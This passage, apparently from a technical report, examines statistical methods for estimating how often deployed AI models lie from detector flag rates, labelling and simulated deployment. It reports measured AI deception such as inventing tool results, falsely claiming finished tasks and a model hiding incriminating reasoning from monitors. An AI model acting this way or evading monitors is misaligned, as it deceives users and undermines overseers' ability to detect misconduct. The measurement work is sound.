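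If the model lies in 2% of responses in one population and 10% in the other, the Hui–Walter method gives estimates of 1% and 5%. It also estimates each detector's sensitivity at 90%, about twice the true figure. The method can only separate responses into two groups by how often the detectors flag them. Here one group is the blatant lies, and the other contains the honest responses and the subtle lies. The equations fit perfectly, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem.

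Shared false alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose all the lies are blatant and make up 2% of responses. Suppose also that 1% of honest responses are fiction, which each detector flags 90% of the time. The method would group the fiction with the lies and estimate a prevalence of about 3%.

Two detectors and two populations give only as many equations as unknowns, which leaves no spare data to test the assumptions. A third detector would give 14 equations for 8 unknowns, so the developer could detect some kinds of dependence, such as two detectors sharing errors that the third does not make. But if all three missed the same subtle lies, the data would still fit the assumptions perfectly.

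Choosing the populations is also difficult. The method works only if their lying rates differ, but a model that lies more often in one setting may also tell different kinds of lies there. Each detector's sensitivity would then differ between populations, which would violate the method's other assumption, that sensitivity is the same in all of them.

### Reporting a range

A developer can choose a range likely to include the detector's error rates, instead of assuming exact values, and report every prevalence consistent with that range. Manski and Molinari (2020) argue for this approach in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. They think it is misguided to report a single figure based on poorly justified assumptions, and prefer to start with weak assumptions that most people would accept, even if the resulting interval is wide.

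Their own intervals were very wide. They estimated that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had caught the coronavirus by 6 April 2020. Most of the uncertainty was about the 99.5% of the state's population who had not been tested. A developer can run a detector on every response, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the detector's error rates and sampling error.

Putting limits on some quantities restricts the estimated lying rate before the developer sees any data. Manski and Molinari assumed that 60% to 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, points out that this already restricts the prevalence. It implies that at least 10% of people with negative results are infected, so the estimate can't reach zero even if nobody tests positive. With the other assumptions in their analysis,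 no data could bring the upper limit below 40%. Similarly, a developer who assumed that at least 1% of unflagged responses were lies could never conclude that the model was honest.

Stoye instead puts limits on the test's sensitivity, and notes that uncertainty about specificity can be handled with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The true sensitivity can vary from one population to another, as long as it stays within the limits. For a lie detector, the possible prevalences are the values of

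(q + Sp′ − 1) / (Se′ + Sp′ − 1)

for every allowed combination of Se′ and Sp′ that gives a result between 0 and 1. As long as the detector flags a larger share of lies than of honest responses, lower sensitivity and higher specificity both raise the result. The upper limit therefore comes from the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity, and the lower limit from the opposite combination.

These are the ranges for a flag rate of 1.16%:

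| Se′ | Sp′ | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.18% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.18% to 0.33% |
| 0.09 to 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.18% to 2% |
| 0.09 to 0.90 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 0 to 7.8% |
| 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 0 to 44% |

The upper limit of 7.8% is (0.0116 − 0.005) / (0.09 − 0.005). The lower limit is zero because a specificity of 0.9884 would account for every flag even if the AI never lied. If the sensitivity is at least 0.09, the flag rate also rules out any specificity below 0.9884, which would have produced more flags than the developer observed.

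The upper limit on the lying rate depends heavily on the lowest sensitivity the developer considers possible. Lowering that sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.02, the two values that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for spontaneous lies, raises the limit from 7.8% to 44%. Unlabelled data can't show which sensitivity is right. If the developer allows for lies that score exactly like honest responses, the upper limit is 100%.

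These ranges don't include sampling error in the flag rate. With 10,000 deployed responses, including it would raise the 7.8% limit to about 10%.

Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, deals with sampling error differently. The method calculates how likely each of many combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity would be to produce the counts in both the validation data and the survey. It rejects the combinations that make those counts too unlikely and reports the range of prevalences that remain.

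For antibody surveys in California, including the one in Santa Clara County, the range was 0 to 2%. If the false positive rate had been about 0.5%, as the validation data suggested, the range would have been 0.7% to 1.5%. A survey in New York gave a range of 13% to 17%, which is much narrower relative to the prevalence because false positives could account for only a small part of the positive results.

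Toulis's calculation still assumes that the test has the same error rates in the validation study and the survey. To allow for a change, a developer would have to choose how much the error rates in deployment could differ from those in validation, and unlabelled data can't show how much to allow.

A developer can sometimes narrow the range by ruling out combinations of error rates. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) considers tests whose error rates are uncertain because the validation labels contain mistakes. The number of positive results in the validation data is known, so if more of them belong to people with the disease, fewer can be false alarms, and high sensitivity goes with high specificity. The extremes of the prevalence range come from pairing low sensitivity with high specificity or the reverse, so excluding those pairs narrows the range.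 This would help a developer whose validation labels are unreliable, but not if the deployed lies were of a different kind, because the validation data would then place no such limit on the detector's sensitivity to them.

A wide range can still be enough to answer some questions. If a developer is confident that the sensitivity is at least 0.09 and the specificity at most 0.995, a flag rate of 1.16% means the model lies in fewer than one in ten responses, or at most about one in ten after allowing for sampling error. The flag rate doesn't show whether the model lies in fewer than one in a hundred.

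Comparing two versions of a model is harder. In the earlier example of an update that seemed to reduce lying, the flag rate fell from 2.78% to 1.97%. If the detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.90 and its specificity anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, the old version could have lied in 1.4% to 27% of its responses and the new one in 0.5% to 17%. The new version might therefore lie much less or much more than the old one. To conclude from the lower flag rate that lying had fallen, the developer would need a reason to think the detector's error rates had changed little between the two versions.

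## Measuring error rates in deployment

Unlabelled data can't show how many lies a detector misses, so someone has to read and label some of the deployed responses. Labelling random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses is enough to estimate both the prevalence of lies and the detector's current error rates.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged responses

Suppose the model in the running example produces a million responses and lies in 2% of them. The detector's sensitivity has fallen to 0.09, but its specificity is still 0.99.

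| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 11,600 | 988,400 |
| Lies | 1,800 | 18,200 |
| Share that are lies | 15.5% | 1.84% |

At first the developer knows only the number of responses in each group. If reviewers label 1,000 random responses from each, they should find about 155 lies among the flagged ones and 18 among the unflagged ones. Weighting the two shares by the size of each group gives the prevalence:

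0.0116 × 15.5% + 0.9884 × 1.84% ≈ 2%.

If a and b are the shares of lies among flagged and unflagged responses, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels, the variance of this estimate is

q²·a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − q)²·b(1 − b)/n₂.

Here the standard error is 0.42 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 1.2% to 2.8%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, because they make up nearly 99% of the traffic.

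The calculation doesn't use any error rates from the validation set, so it doesn't matter whether they have changed. It also gives the new error rates. Flagged lies make up 0.18% of all responses and lies make up about 2%, so the detector's sensitivity in deployment is about 0.09. Allowing for the uncertainty in the prevalence, the sensitivity is between about 0.06 and 0.15.

The method assumes that the samples are random and the labels are right. If reviewers mistook 0.5% of honest responses for lies, the estimate would rise from 2% to about 2.5%. An AI judge could label responses more cheaply, but its error rates would matter in the same way. Doubts about what counts as a lie also remain, and lies that reviewers can't recognise would go uncounted in both groups.

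Checking only the flagged responses, where lies are easiest to find, gives a lower bound on the prevalence, because it leaves out every lie the detector missed. In this example, it would confirm 1,800 lies in a million responses, or 0.18%.

The lower bound could easily be mistaken for the true rate, because the corrected estimate using the old error rates is also 0.18%. If that estimate were right, about 14% of flags would be correct. Reviewers would find that about 15.5% are correct, and 1,000 labels are too few to reliably distinguish the two figures. Checking only the flags would therefore seem to confirm an estimate that is too low by a factor of eleven.

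A small check of unflagged responses would be much more informative. If the detector still caught 90% of lies, the chance of finding at least one lie in 200 random unflagged responses would be less than 4%. If it caught only 9%, the chance would be about 98%. So 200 labels are probably enough to show that something is wrong, although measuring the prevalence takes many more.

### The cost when lies are rare

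If the model lies in 0.1% of its responses, a sample of 1,000 unflagged responses contains about one lie on average, and 40% of such samples contain none. A developer who found no lies in the sample would estimate the prevalence from the flagged lies alone, at 0.009%. The estimate would be about 0.11% with one lie in the sample and about 0.21% with two. Even with exactly one lie, which gives nearly the right estimate, the developer could conclude only that the prevalence was probably between 0.01% and 0.6%.

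This table shows how many unflagged responses reviewers must label to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the true prevalence, if the detector catches 9% of lies. The last column assumes five minutes per response.

| True prevalence | Unflagged responses to label | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 14,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.01% | 140,000 | 12,000 |

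A model that lies a tenth as often requires ten times as many labels, whereas measuring specificity precisely enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction requires a hundred times as many honest responses.

### Getting more from each label

Reviewers can save some work by choosing high-scoring responses for labelling more often than low-scoring ones, including high-scoring responses that fall below the threshold. If they are ten times as likely to label a high-scoring response, each lie they find in that group counts a tenth as much as a lie found among the low-scoring responses. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

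The saving depends on how well the scores separate lies from honest responses. In the earlier score model, where spontaneous lies average 1.0 and honest responses average 0, dividing the responses into four score ranges and splitting 2,000 labels optimally among them is about as precise as labelling 2,500 responses at random. Labelling too few low-scoring responses is risky. If reviewers labelled only one in 10,000 of them, finding a single lie would add 10,000 lies to the estimate, or one percentage point for a million responses.

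Reviewers can also choose what to label as they go. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method for doing this with the help of AI judges. Its confidence intervals remain valid whenever the reviewers stop. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share that were misinformation with an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best alternative needed 742. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be of little use for estimating a lying rate of 2%.

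In prediction-powered inference, reviewers label a random sample of all the traffic, and the developer uses the sample to estimate how far the flag rate is from the true rate of lying. Suppose 2,000 labelled responses contain 40 lies, and the detector flagged 23 of the 2,000. The flags undercount the lies by 17 in 2,000, or 0.85 percentage points. Adding this to the flag rate of 1.16% for the full million responses gives an estimated lying rate of about 2%.

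PPI++, which did better than the borrowed correction in Fiedler's test, adjusts how much the detector's output counts:

π̂ = share of lies in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample).

Chen and colleagues show that when there is far more unlabelled data than labelled, the best λ is close to the share of lies among flagged responses minus the share among unflagged ones. This λ is about 0.65 for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and about 0.14 for one with a sensitivity of 0.09, so a poor detector has little influence on the result.

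Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, from 2,000 labels when the true prevalence is 2%:

| Method | Se′ = 0.90 | Se′ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the detector | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | 0.31 |

When the sensitivity falls, these methods stay unbiased but become less precise. The confidence interval widens, so the developer can see that there is a problem. The detector that catches 9% of lies saves no labels, and splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged responses is worse than ignoring the detector. The best split would put only about 60 of the 2,000 labels on flagged responses.

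Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the traffic the developer wants to know about. If the labels come from a validation set in which half the responses are lies, the basic formula is the one that gave 7.3% instead of 2% in the earlier comparison of five estimates. Chen and colleagues leave such differences between the labelled and unlabelled data to future work. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation also assume that the choice of which responses to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although extensions exist for when it does.

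When the labels come from the right traffic, prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of them than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues prove that it has a lower variance in large samples unless the judge is perfect. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the data labelled, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction. Their simulations only covered outcomes with a prevalence of 10% or more, so they don't show how well the intervals work when lies are rarer than that.

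Developers with very few labels may want to use what they already believe about the detector. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that restricts a judge's error rates to a plausible range, which lowers the variance but adds what the study calls a minor bias. The bias would not be minor if a developer set the range using instructed lies. A rule that sensitivity must be at least 0.8 would exclude the true value of 0.09, so the correction would again use the wrong sensitivity.

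### Planted lies

A developer can insert known lies into the traffic and count how many the detector flags. This takes little work, because the developer chooses how many lies to insert and doesn't have to search for rare ones or label them. It is a good way to check whether the detector still works at all after a change to the software or the model.

Planting lies measures the detector's sensitivity only for lies like the planted ones. If a developer planted 500 instructed lies in the running example, the detector would flag about 450. The developer would conclude that the sensitivity was still 0.90 and that the model lied in 0.18% of its responses.

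A developer can make planted lies more realistic. Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models lie without being instructed to and state the hidden belief in their reasoning, which makes the labels more reliable. However, these lies come from a model with different weights. The developer can avoid this problem by using scenarios that tempt the deployed model to lie. In the running example, such scenarios would have revealed the low sensitivity, since the 0.09 comes from lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected in this way. The developer would still have to guess which temptations matter in deployment.

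OpenAI has tested a monitor for misbehaviour by its internal coding agents on both artificial and real cases. The system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report published with the model, gives the monitor's sensitivity as 100% and 99.1% on two artificial test sets. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline cases, this fell to 69%. The artificial tests therefore predicted the results well for clear cases but not for borderline ones.

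Even the 97.6% may be too high. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has rated 3 or 4. If they found the 21 transcripts this way, the sample would over-represent cases the monitor can catch. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar bias.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. For each known category, it removed the description from the monitor's prompt and reran the monitor. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. A developer could test an AI judge of lies in the same way. The test works only for judges that follow a written description, and the underlying model may still recognise a category after its description is removed.

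### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make test conversations realistic by taking them from deployment. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to do this before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI judge checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including several kinds of deception. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecast from the replacements was right.

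Sampling conversations from real traffic removes many of the differences between validation and deployment. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and realised rates for 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. It reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

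A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation didn't beat this simple forecast overall. The simulation did better where behaviour changed, and was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

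These are the results for five kinds of deception, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
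| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple. But for the behaviour at the top of the table, which is the closest to a lie as this report defines it, the simulation forecast a fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, and the actual rate rose. The largest error was at the bottom of the table, for "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as forecast.

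Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, rather than to changes in what users asked. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses from its own real conversations. The rewrites should have given the same rates as deployment, but sometimes didn't. They estimate that with perfectly realistic software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one likely cause, so future forecasts may be better.

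### The same judge on both sides

All of these are rates at which the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, flagged lies. The same judge measured both the forecast and the outcome, so their agreement doesn't show that either is the true prevalence. If the judge missed half of all lies in both sets of conversations, both rates would be half of what they should be and the forecast would still look accurate. False positives could also inflate both rates without making the forecast look wrong. A false positive rate of 0.32% could account for the entire measured rate of 322.3 per 100,000 (0.32%).

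Williams and colleagues say that their measurements depend on the accuracy of their judges, which may be imperfect. They reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they refer readers to the GPT-5 card, which describes how OpenAI validated the deception monitor from the earlier comparison with o3. On an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had a sensitivity of 84%, and 81% of its flags were correct. These figures are for one general monitor, not for each of the 20 categories, and they combine minor and serious kinds of deception.

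They also aren't enough to correct a flag rate, because the share of correct flags depends on how much of the dataset was deceptive. If that share is d, the false positive rate is

0.84 × (0.19/0.81) × d/(1 − d).

The monitor's flag rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 2.1%, and the corrected estimate depends on what share of the validation conversations were deceptive. If 2% were deceptive, the false positive rate would be 0.4% and the corrected estimate would be 2.0%. The estimate would be 1.3% if 5% were deceptive, and about zero if 10% were. If half were deceptive, the estimate would be −27%, which is impossible, so the false positive rate in ordinary use could not have been the same as in validation.

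OpenAI has since found signs of the same problem in its simulations. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal information from the conversations caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other. If the effect did differ, the judge's specificity differed between the two models even though the judge and the conversations were the same.

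A fall in flags is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The new model was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitors read, so they may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If false alarms were negligible, the monitors' sensitivity would have had to halve to explain the whole fall. At least some of the improvement is probably real, though the flags alone aren't enough to determine how much. Other tests also found better behaviour, and most of the evidence that the model can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to try.

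Labelling responses would help separate these explanations, and the developer could do this before release using simulated conversations. If the judge flagged responses at a rate of 322.3 per 100,000, a simulation of 100,000 conversations would produce few enough for reviewers to read them all, along with a random sample of the rest. Their labels would give the judge's error rates on the new model in realistic conversations. These rates would apply in deployment only to the extent that the simulated lies resembled real ones, so the developer would still need to label some responses after release.

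Simulation also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. This is the same idea as sampling by detector score, and it has the same weakness if lies occur in conversations that nobody thought were risky.

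### Conversations from outside the company

Outside researchers can't normally read a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the flag rates with those from real use.

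The correlation was 0.65. In a separate comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat result is fairly good, given that the data was collected in 2023 and 2024, when people used AI quite differently, and about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages.

WildChat did worst, however, on many of the behaviours closest to lying. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in six categories that they associate with AI agents, including fabricated facts, false claims about tools and false claims to have finished a task. They also treated the judge's rates in real use as the truth, so their comparison can't reveal errors that the judge makes on both sets of conversations.

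Anyone can read and label the responses in WildChat, so outside researchers could use it to measure a detector's error rates on realistic conversations, at least for ordinary chat.

Another public source is the incidents that users post online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts from X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. The ratio of incidents to transcripts, 0.38%, isn't a prevalence, because the researchers searched for posts with relevant keywords and people post conversations because something unusual happened. The incidents could still provide spontaneous lies for testing a detector, though only lies that somebody noticed.

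### What a prevalence report should state

A developer who publishes a lying rate should say which model wrote the validation responses used to measure the detector's error rates, how those responses were labelled and which threshold was used. The developer should report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of examples behind each. If the report instead gives the share of flags that were correct, it must also give the share of lies in the validation set, or readers can't correct the flag rate. A developer who uses one model's error rates for another should also report Fiedler's two diagnostics, with confidence intervals.

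The report should give the detector's sensitivity to each kind of lie tested. If the developer tested only instructed lies, the report should state that the sensitivity to spontaneous lies is unknown.

A published estimate should also include the dates and a description of the traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, and they say their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. In their data, flag rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the variation within a deployment.

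Without labels from deployment, a developer's report should give a range of prevalences that allows for changed error rates, and explain how the developer chose the lowest sensitivity it assumed. With labels, the report should say how many unflagged responses reviewers checked and how many lies they found, even if they found none. If reviewers find no lies in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses, up to about 0.3% of all unflagged responses could still be lies. If reviewers checked only flagged responses, the developer should present the result as a lower bound on prevalence.
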